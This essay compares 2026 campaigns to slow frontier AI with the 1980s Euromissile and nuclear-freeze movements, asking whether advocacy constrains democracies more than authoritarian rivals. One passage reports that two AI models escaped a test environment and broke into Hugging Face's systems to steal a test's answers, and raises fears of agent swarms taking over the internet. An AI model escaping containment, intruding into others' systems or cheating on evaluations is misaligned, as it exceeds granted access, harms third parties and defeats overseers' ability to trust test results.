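# Whether AI safety advocacy constrains democracies more than authoritarian rivals

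## The claim and the background it needs

The one-sided constraint claim is that public pressure for restraint limits open societies but leaves their authoritarian rivals free to carry on. Critics of campaigns to slow AI apply it to the United States and China. They argue that voters, researchers and protesters can push the American government or American companies into slowing down, but nobody can do the same in Beijing, so the pressure hands China the lead. Western governments made a related charge in the early 1980s, when they accused nuclear disarmament movements of serving Soviet propaganda. Historians can check much of that older dispute against archives, which is not yet possible for AI.

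AI safety advocacy is organised pressure from the public, experts or employees to slow, limit or regulate AI because of its dangers. It usually targets frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some advocates want a pause, which temporarily stops some AI development, while others want pacing, which slows development without stopping it. Either kind of restraint is unilateral if one side holds back alone and mutual if both sides hold back on agreed or matching terms. Mutual restraint usually needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other complies.

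### The claim in its strongest form

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most careful version of the claim, and he shares the advocates' fears. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about the dangers of AI, but he also argues in it that nobody could stop the technology or even slow it substantially. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, he wrote, so if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He reasoned that the technology has enormous economic and military value and that no meaningful mechanism exists to enforce a halt.

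Amodei did leave a narrow exception. If democracies denied autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, they would slow those rivals by a few years. They could then spend that buffer on building more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. On this view the amount of restraint that a democracy can afford depends on the size of its lead. In Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company put the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and described the main task as not squandering it. Others see a thinner margin. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a Stanford index that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. (Amodei himself had moved by September 2026, when he proposed a plan to slow AI that included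 coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".)

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, put the claim more bluntly that same month. On 15 September he told reporters that a moratorium on AI development was impossible because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Two days earlier he had called the loss of that edge a national security threat (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

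Johnson was objecting to Congress imposing a halt, not to every kind of restraint. He told Reuters and other reporters that companies could slow down if they wished, that he favoured independent auditors, and that he expected Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to make commitments to each other. His reasoning has a gap, because if the leading American companies all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as it would under a statute. The main difference is that the companies could speed up again without waiting for Congress.

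Leavy (2026) takes the claim further in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that Amodei's September plan also threatens American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because it calls for inspections and tests before release and for an owner who can withdraw a model afterwards. Leavy argues that China already leads in open-weight models, so the plan would restrain the United States where it is weakest.

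### Four steps and what would test them

The claim contains four separate assertions:

1. Public pressure changes policy in open states.
2. Public pressure does not change policy in closed states.
3. Closed states exploit the pressure on their open rivals.
4. When an open state holds back, its rival does not match the restraint.

The claim doesn't depend on the assertion about exploitation, since a rival that does nothing in response still gains ground when its competitor stops. It does depend on the others. If pressure fails even in open states, advocacy doesn't put democracies at a disadvantage, though it also fails to achieve its aim. And if a closed government matches its rival's restraint for its own reasons, such as expense or fear of the same technology, the open side loses no ground, even though protesters had no influence on that government.

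A protest followed by a concession is not enough to show that pressure works in open states, because cost, technical failure or an election may explain the concession just as well. Good evidence would be cabinet papers in which ministers gave the protests as their reason, or a pattern of projects that governments dropped where opposition was strong and completed where it was weak. A government going ahead despite enormous protest would count against the claim, as would a gap between words and conduct. Phifer reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slowing their models' development, but that doesn't show they have slowed it. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that public worry about AI had not yet led to policy changes, and that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation because so much money was at stake. If he was right, advocacy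 was barely constraining the United States then.

For closed states, the claim would be supported by evidence that officials ignored or jailed campaigners, together with internal records giving other reasons for their decisions. Records of leaders citing foreign scientists or protests abroad would count against it, as would evidence that a transnational network (scientists, doctors, activists or officials who work together across borders to change government policy) had changed a decision. Researchers can read a good part of the Soviet record, but the Chinese leadership's deliberations on AI remain secret, so a failure to find influence in Beijing in 2026 means less than a failure to find it in Moscow in 1983.

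To show that a rival exploited a movement, one must show that it tried, that its efforts reached people, and that they changed an outcome. The Soviet Union called such efforts active measures, a term that covered overt and covert operations to influence politics abroad, including front organisations, forgeries and secret funding. The charge that a rival merely benefited from a movement is weaker, though politicians often conflate the two. In *역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨*, the Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media on 14 September 2026 of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that only China would welcome. The experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, however, described the American calls to slow down as another way to contain China, and one of them predicted that no company would really slow. A state newspaper is a poor guide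 to what leaders think in private, but the article does not show Beijing welcoming the slowdown.

Whether rivals match restraint is the hardest of the four to judge, because the answer depends on how long one waits and on what caused the second side to move. A rival that kept building for years after the other side stopped would support the claim. Reciprocal cuts that held up under verification would count against it, most of all if one side's restraint had prompted them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, assumes that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a way to find out, in which one company stops its work on new capabilities, moves those staff to safety and product work, and resumes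 training if nobody follows. This limits the loss if restraint goes unmatched. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause had influenced anyone.

### Why open and closed states might respond differently

Critics in an open state can exert pressure in several ways. Candidates who ignore an angry public can lose elections, and AI was already a major election issue in the United States in 2026. Courts can block a ministry or a company. Journalists can publish what insiders tell them, and researchers who leave an AI company can say why, as some from Anthropic and Google did in 2026. Where companies are privately owned, staff and customers can also press them without going through the government.

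Established institutions also carry public pressure to governments. *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*, by Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues, shows how West German political parties, trade unions and churches all became forums for the missile dispute of the early 1980s. The deepest split was among the Social Democrats, whose chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had helped bring about the missile decision. More than a million West Germans joined protests in the autumn of 1983. In Moscow, by contrast, the independent peace group that formed in June 1982 had eleven members, according to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?*, and its bulletin later reported that activists were harassed and imprisoned.

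But campaigners who are free to lobby a legislature may still fail. The same freedom lets companies and defence ministries lobby it, often with far more money. West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, approved the missiles despite the million protesters.

The opposing hypothesis starts from the same facts and reaches nearly the reverse conclusion. An open state changes course slowly because many people can say no. Amodei complained in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that Congress can take several years to act while AI transforms itself. A centralised state has far fewer people to convince. Once its leaders change their minds, no opposition party or independent court can block the new policy, so it can take effect quickly. Political scientists have developed this idea into a theory of strong and weak states. Marches would achieve little in a centralised state, but a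 few trusted scientists with access to the leader might achieve a great deal.

Both hypotheses can be true, since one concerns mass pressure and the other expert persuasion. Expert persuasion has a serious drawback for anyone who wants lasting restraint. A leader who can adopt a policy overnight can drop it just as quickly, and few people inside the country could object or even make the change public.

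### Safety advocacy and opposition to data centres

Many Americans who oppose AI projects are worried about data centres near them, not about losing control of AI. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) describes alarm among voters of both parties about lost farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills. It also describes communities trying to block construction.

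Opposition to data centres is a separate movement from safety advocacy, and some leading figures in the safety debate think it has the wrong target. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that data centres' water use was not a problem and that banning the buildings would not address the real concerns. The two movements overlap in places. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and prominent critic of data-centre expansion, wants guardrails on AI too. But she told Fox News that they should also make sure "China doesn't win the AI race", in a report reposted as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

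A county that refuses a building permit for a data center may well slow American AI, perhaps more directly than any open letter does, because frontier models need vast computing power. That would show that local opposition constrains an open society, but it would show that safety advocacy does only if fear of AI's dangers had moved the county board. Trump's post of 14 September treated local opposition and safety advocacy as parts of a single conspiracy.

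### The missiles of 1977 to 1987

The older test case concerns the Euromissiles, the medium-range nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union and the United States based in Europe or aimed at it from the late 1970s. The Soviet SS-20 was mobile and carried three accurate warheads. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres let it hit any Western European capital, but the US-Soviet talks on intercontinental missiles did not cover it. NATO, the Western military alliance, had no equivalent weapon. The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt and others feared that in a crisis an American president would have to either fire intercontinental missiles, inviting an attack on American cities, or abandon Europe.

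NATO answered with the dual-track decision of December 1979. Its ministers offered immediate talks on limiting the SS-20s and said that, if the talks failed, the alliance would deploy 572 new American missiles from 1983, made up of 108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. West Germany would host all the Pershing IIs and some of the cruise missiles, and Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would host the rest.

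Who started the contest is still disputed. Work on the Pershing II and the cruise missile began around 1970, years before the first SS-20 entered service. Becker-Schaum and colleagues describe one interpretation in which Moscow built the SS-20 partly because it expected these missiles, but Moscow called the SS-20 routine modernisation.

Against this background, activists in Europe launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, which sought a nuclear-free zone from Poland to Portugal. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign called for a mutual, verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Both campaigns asked for restraint from both sides, and one European pamphlet was titled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*. But a movement can demand mutual restraint and still put pressure on only one side. The European protesters often aimed their criticism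 at NATO and Washington, as the Wilson Center account notes, and Western governments were the ones that protesters could vote out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1977 | Schmidt warns in a London speech that the superpower talks leave out missiles that threaten Europe |
| Late 1977 | The first SS-20 unit becomes operational |
| December 1979 | NATO adopts the dual-track decision; Soviet troops invade Afghanistan twelve days later |
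| April 1980 | Activists launch the European Nuclear Disarmament appeal |
| November 1981 | President Ronald Reagan proposes the "zero option": no new American missiles if Moscow removes its SS-20s and older medium-range missiles. Moscow refuses |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" |
| October 1983 | About five million people worldwide join disarmament demonstrations |
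| November 1983 | The Bundestag approves deployment, the first missiles arrive, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks in Geneva |
| March 1985 | The talks resume |
| 1987 | Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which abolishes both sides' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |

Historians judge the movement differently depending on which of these dates they end with. Becker-Schaum and colleagues conclude that it failed in its short-term aim when the missiles arrived in 1983. In the Wilson Center account, the movement achieved its aims with the 1987 treaty, although by then NATO had carried out the deployment that the protesters had tried to stop.

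## How the 1980s disarmament movements affected NATO decisions

NATO governments made several nuclear decisions under public pressure between 1977 and 1987, and some turned out differently from the 1983 deployment. Protest seems to have had the most influence where a cabinet depended on a few wavering legislators or a nervous ally, and the least where a government had a solid majority.

| Decision | Result | What happened |
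|---|---|---|
| Nuclear roles for Dutch fighters and patrol planes | Cancelled | The Dutch cabinet dropped them in 1985 when it accepted cruise missiles |
| West Germany's old Pershing IA missiles | Cancelled | Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed in August 1987 to give them up |
| Neutron bomb | Delayed | President Jimmy Carter deferred production in 1978; Reagan ordered it in 1981 but kept the warheads out of Europe |
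| Cruise missiles in the Netherlands | Delayed | The government postponed its decision three times and accepted in 1985; the INF Treaty came before the missiles did |
| MX, a new American intercontinental missile | Delayed and reduced | Congress held up production money in 1982, then released it for a smaller force |
| American position on missile talks | Reworded | Reagan offered the zero option and softened his language, but kept to the deployment schedule |
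| New missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium | Went ahead | The first three countries received them from November 1983 and Belgium from March 1985 |

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that gave off more radiation and less blast than similar warheads. NATO planners wanted it to kill the crews of invading Soviet tanks with less damage to the surrounding West German towns. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk 2015), which draws on Dutch, German and American records, dates the controversy to a single newspaper article. NATO officials had discussed the weapon since 1976 without objections, but on 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus of the Washington Post reported that an American budget bill contained money for it. Opponents soon described it as a bomb that killed people and spared buildings, and in July Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat,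 called it "a symbol of the perversion of thought".

The US Senate would fund production of the neutron bomb only if Carter certified that it served the national interest. Since the weapon was meant for Europe, he wanted European governments to promise first that they would take it. Schmidt wanted the United States to decide on production alone, after which the alliance could decide on deployment, provided that West Germany was not the only host. The other suitable hosts were Belgium and the Netherlands, so Schmidt's condition gave Dutch politics far more weight in NATO than it normally had.

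The Dutch Communist Party had just lost five of its seven seats in parliament when it launched a "Stop the Neutron Bomb" campaign in August 1977. The campaign eventually collected 1.2 million signatures. The Soviet and East German governments helped, though Dutch and American intelligence agencies both accepted that the public opposition was genuine. In February 1978 the Council of Churches warned the cabinet that the churches would appeal to the consciences of their members.

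The government could not easily ignore any of this, because Dries van Agt's centre-right coalition held only 77 of the 150 seats, and six of its own Christian Democrats, later about ten, had refused to promise it their votes. The Social Democratic opposition took the opportunity to propose a motion asking the cabinet to reject the weapon. The motion's sponsor, Bram Stemerdink, had opposed any such unilateral step when he was defence minister four months earlier. His successor as minister, Roelof Kruisinga, broke with the cabinet and resigned on 3 March. Five days later parliament passed a non-binding resolution against production, which some newspapers, including The Press in *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978), wrongly reported as a ban on deployment.

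The Dutch cabinet minutes show that ministers were concerned about public opinion. On 17 February the justice minister, Job de Ruiter, told his colleagues that the population would not accept such a weapon, and that public criticism of NATO would grow if the country had to take part. On 7 March Dutch officials told the West Germans that domestic resistance ruled out deployment in the Netherlands.

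By then Washington and Bonn had nearly agreed on a compromise. The United States would announce production of the warheads and offer not to deploy them if Moscow gave up the SS-20. If Moscow refused, the allies would accept them. Reluctant governments, including the Dutch, could say nothing in public. Carter's advisers brought him this plan on the weekend of 18 March, and he turned it down. On 4 April he asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, whether Bonn would deploy the weapon alone. Genscher could only repeat his government's conditions, and a few days later Carter announced the deferral.

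Accounts differ on how much protest influenced Carter's decision. Van Dijk finds no evidence that Carter singled out the Dutch. He thinks that Carter was reluctant from the start and concluded that enough political support would never materialise. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told van Dijk that opposition from Andrew Young, the ambassador to the United Nations, helped decide the matter. Viola (2015) disputes both of the usual explanations, Carter's moral qualms and European resistance, and argues that Carter judged that the political damage would outweigh the military benefits. But hostile public opinion accounted for much of that damage, so Viola's account still leaves protest an indirect role. *Support for Carter* (The Press, 1978) reports that Schmidt told parliament that Bonn had informed Washington six months earlier that it would take the weapon. Van Dijk dates the formal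 West German position to January 1978, and it came with conditions that nobody had met.

Carter did not cancel the programme, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* points out. Reagan decided in the summer of 1981 to go ahead with production, but the warheads stayed in the United States. The protesters had kept the weapon out of Europe and delayed its production by about three years.

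The claim that advocacy constrains democracies more than authoritarian rivals fits this case fairly well. The Soviet Union went on deploying SS-20s, and van Dijk writes that opponents had interrupted the arms race "just on one side and only temporarily". Carter's reversal on the battlefield warhead also left NATO looking unable to carry out its own plans. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, notes that some historians explain the dual-track decision partly by the alliance's need to restore its unity afterwards. If they are right, the campaign against the warhead made a larger deployment more likely.

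### The Euromissiles in the five host countries

The protests of the early 1980s were much larger. In October 1981 about 250,000 people marched in Bonn, a similar number in London, and 200,000 each in Brussels and Rome. As many as 400,000 turned out in Amsterdam the next month. In 1983, 500,000 turned out in Rome and about 550,000 in The Hague. Polls showed stable majorities against deployment in all five host countries.

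In both 1980 and 1984, between 68 and 92 percent of respondents in each of the five countries also called NATO membership essential. Cary notes that the historian who compiled these polls reports no results for a question about the dual-track decision itself, which offered talks as well as missiles. Voters in Britain, Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands all elected governments that favoured deployment shortly before the missiles were due. Many people seem to have disliked the missiles but voted on other issues. Becker-Schaum and colleagues cite the journalist Josef Joffe, who argued at the time that economic and social issues mattered more to voters than foreign policy.

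In West Germany the protesters won over a major party, the Social Democrats, but too late. The mass congresses of the Protestant churches in Hamburg in 1981 and Hanover in 1983 gave them a national platform. Trade unionists divided largely by generation. Older officials remembered communist repression of unions in East Germany and did not want to undermine Helmut Schmidt, a Social Democratic chancellor. Schmidt was still losing his party's support, and in September 1982 the Free Democrats left his coalition and helped replace him with the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl.

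Whether the missiles brought Schmidt down is still disputed. The coalition broke up over the budget, but Genscher, who led the Free Democrats, wrote in his memoirs that he had come to believe NATO's decision could no longer be carried out with the Social Democrats. Willy Brandt, the Social Democrats' chairman, denied that the party had failed its chancellor.

In West Germany's March 1983 election, the parties that supported deployment won 56 percent of the vote, against 38 percent for the Social Democrats and 6 percent for the new Green Party. That November, all but a handful of delegates at a Social Democratic congress voted against deployment, with Schmidt in the minority. The Bundestag approved the missiles a few days later by 286 votes to 226. If the party had turned against deployment while it still governed, NATO's plan would have been in serious trouble, because no other country was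 due to host the Pershing IIs and Schmidt had insisted that his country would not deploy alone.

Britain and Italy went ahead with less conflict in parliament. Margaret Thatcher had won a large majority in June 1983, a year after the Falklands War, over a Labour Party that promised to refuse the missiles. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament kept growing after the missiles arrived and had 100,000 national members by early 1985, according to the Wilson Center, but its growth did not lead to the removal of any missiles. In Italy, two-thirds of the people of Comiso, the Sicilian town chosen for the base, signed a petition against it, but the Socialist-led government built it anyway.

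Belgium wavered for longer before taking its first missiles in March 1985. The Wilson Center's *A mass psychotic movement washing over the country like a wave*, an introduction to Dutch government documents, attributes the Belgian cabinet's difficulties in 1979 partly to the turmoil in the Netherlands.

The Dutch case shows most clearly how public pressure influenced a government through parliament. In autumn 1979 van Agt's government asked NATO to halve the deployment, and then to decide on building the missiles separately from stationing them. The allies refused both requests, although Carter promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe, which met one of the Dutch concerns. Van Agt still depended on Christian Democrats who opposed the missiles, and he feared that if his coalition fell, a government more critical of NATO would replace it. He therefore toured five allied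 capitals in December to seek support for a compromise in which the Netherlands would endorse the alliance's plan but wait two years before deciding whether to accept its share of 48 cruise missiles.

The Netherlands took six years to decide. The government postponed the decision in December 1981 and again in June 1984, when it said that it would accept the missiles if the Soviet Union went beyond the 378 SS-20s it then had. Moscow did not take up this offer of matched restraint. By November 1985 NATO estimated that the Soviet Union had 441, the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan* reported, and the cabinet approved deployment despite petitions with almost four million signatures in a country of 14 million. The prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, told parliament that Moscow might read further delay as a sign that it could still get one-sided Western cuts without negotiating.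 He made this one-sided constraint argument after his government had already offered matched restraint.

As a concession to the protesters, the Dutch cabinet cut its armed forces' wartime nuclear roles from six to two, although NATO was already phasing out two of the four it dropped. The British defence secretary called the move "profoundly disturbing". De Ruiter, by then defence minister, replied that parliament might otherwise have refused the missiles, according to The Press' *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction*. Parliament did approve the deployment treaty in February 1986, but only by 79 votes to 70. The missiles were due in 1988, but the INF Treaty made them unnecessary.

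The Dutch postponements had little military effect on NATO, because the Dutch share was about 8 percent of the planned missiles and deployment went ahead elsewhere. The political effect was potentially larger, because each postponement gave opponents of the missiles in Belgium and West Germany an allied government to point to. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had worried about this in 1979.

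### The freeze in American politics

The American freeze campaign owed much of its reach to how its founder, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg, worded its demand. In 1979 several peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to ask the same of the Soviet Union, saying that the great majority of Americans would then agree with them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Some activists found the campaign too cautious. One of them, who had been jailed after protests at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, recalls in Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) that it seemed wary of direct action.

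The freeze campaign's caution helped it win wide support. About 750,000 people rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982, according to a Macmillan history textbook, and other estimates run to a million. That autumn, voters approved nonbinding freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in August 1982 but adopted a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149.

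The House adopted a weaker freeze resolution than the marchers had asked for. Opponents had amended it heavily, and Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but still refused to support it, as The Press reported in *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The Senate rejected the freeze later that year, and it never became policy.

Reagan's administration worked hard to weaken the nuclear freeze movement. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Reagan claimed in November 1982 that Soviet agents had instigated the movement, and that his officials lobbied fiercely in both chambers of Congress. The White House also used abortion to pull religious supporters away from the freeze coalition. *The Challenge of Peace*, an archival study of the campaign, reports that officials at the highest levels privately conceded that the antinuclear revolt was potentially the most important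 national security challenge they faced. This shows that they feared the movement, but not that they changed any weapons programme because of it.

The MX missile is the best candidate for such a change. In December 1982 Congress refused Reagan's request for money to start producing it immediately. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation and credited the freeze, but noted that Congress had only delayed the money. In May 1983, the month it passed the freeze resolution, the House voted to release funds for the MX. The air force eventually fielded 50 of the missiles, half the number Reagan had wanted. The freeze can be credited with only part of that reduction, because members of Congress had other reasons to doubt the MX, above all that nobody had found a convincing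 way to protect it from a first strike.

Reagan's language changed sooner than his programmes did. Early in his presidency, officials talked openly of limited and survivable nuclear war. In April 1982, as the freeze gathered support in Congress, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In March 1983 he proposed a missile defence system. Santese points out in *The SDI* that he did so during the antinuclear mobilisation, while the MX vote was still undecided. The timing suggests a political motive but does not prove one. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons may explain both speeches just as well as the protests do.

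Reagan's readiness to negotiate owed more to West European pressure than to the American freeze movement. In early 1981, before the freeze movement had much national strength, West European leaders were urging Washington to resume the missile talks. The administration was sharply divided over the issue, as Wittner recounts in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The European leaders needed talks partly because of protests in their own countries. In 1979 the West German and Dutch governments had asked NATO to mention the possibility of a zero outcome, hoping to calm antinuclear opinion, but the Carter administration refused because it feared endangering the missile deployment.

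Reagan's administration saw that offering a zero option could also help the deployment. In October 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued that if the United States seriously tried for a zero option and Moscow refused, the Europeans would have no alternative to accepting the missiles. Reagan announced the offer the next month. Public pressure therefore changed the American negotiating position, but in a way that officials expected to weaken the protesters.

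### Defeat, or a lasting change in opinion?

Cary writes that the movement's political perspectives "proved fallacious", that the dual-track decision rather than the protests produced the later disarmament, and that the wider public had elected the governments that carried out the policy. He does credit the movement with deepening democratic participation and making the public more aware of technical issues. Historians give the American movement more influence over policy. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Henry Richard Maar III's book of the same name, endorses his argument that the campaign changed the terms of debate and significantly affected Reagan's policies as well as his rhetoric.

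These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Cary mainly asks whether the protesters were right about the missiles, while Maar asks whether they had influence. A movement could be wrong about the effects of deployment and still make the next deployment harder.

There is some evidence that the disarmament movement changed public opinion in West Germany. In *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, Gassert compares polls from 1983 and 1987. In September 1983, 53 percent of West Germans said they feared a threat from the East. Four years later, 63 percent saw no such threat. By May 1987, only 18 percent thought nuclear weapons were necessary to deter the Soviet Union, while 57 percent thought conventional weapons would be enough.

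Those numbers are not enough to separate the movement's influence from Gorbachev's. He had led the Soviet Union since 1985 and was very popular in West Germany, and a less frightening adversary would have changed opinion even without the protests. Gassert leaves open whether the shift was Gorbachev's doing or a late victory for the movement.

He makes a more specific argument about Kohl, who agreed in August 1987 to scrap 72 Pershing IAs, ageing West German missiles whose nuclear warheads the United States controlled. Three months earlier, Kohl had told the Bundestag that the missiles had never been part of the superpowers' talks. Several pressures on him grew in between. His Free Democratic partners were moving towards the Social Democrats and Greens on the issue, which threatened him with a hostile majority. His party had lost ground in state elections, his allies were growing impatient,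 and he did not want anything to spoil a planned visit by the East German leader.

Activists were also planning blockades of the missile depots, and Gassert thinks the prospect of another autumn like 1983 made Kohl hesitate. But the movement was shrinking by then, and far fewer people joined the 1987 Easter marches than four or five years earlier. The threat from his coalition partner was probably more pressing.

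According to Becker-Schaum and colleagues, Kohl's government also came to believe in the second half of the 1980s that it could not face another public debate over modernising NATO's short-range missiles, even though it thought its handling of the Euromissiles had strengthened its position.

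## How pressure for AI restraint affects companies and governments in democracies

In the 1980s governments decided which missiles to deploy, so protesters had to win over ministers and legislators. Private companies decide how fast AI advances, and much of the pressure on them in 2026 came from their own staff and chief executives. By early December that pressure had helped produce a voluntary accord at the White House and some voluntary delays at Anthropic. A few American states had passed laws requiring companies to disclose more about safety, but none made a company slow down. Residents who objected to data centres had blocked or delayed projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

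### Employees and chief executives

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

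The statement calls on the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. It does not ask any company to slow down. It also describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which lends considerable support to the one-sided constraint claim.

Support for the statement varied a lot between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who backed the statement, reproduced a tally in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. He noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. On the first day, 267 of 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of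 the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits, thought the statement understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying civilisation, while the statement says only that a better future "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let more people sign. The vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether signatories support any particular restraint. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

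Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about how advanced AI goes wrong from the weak models of that time.

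His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is legally awkward because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. So although a democracy can require restraint by law, its competition law can also make it harder for companies to agree on restraint.

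The heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a former US Treasury official, described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week, so the companies had a strong financial reason to agree in public and change little.

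On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

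Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, so those incidents may have contributed more to it than the employees' statement or Amodei's essay. Trump was not trying to slow the industry, since he backed building more data centres the same day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government would be able to block a company from releasing a dangerous model or from training one and using it internally. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", an argument similar to one he had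 made in January.

Anthropic also restrained itself in two new ways. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks between November and January. Michael Parekh reports both commitments in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) and adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost it much.

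### How much a waiting period would slow AI

Amodei suggested that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time this would gain.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) gives a rough estimate for a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable.

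| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
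| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
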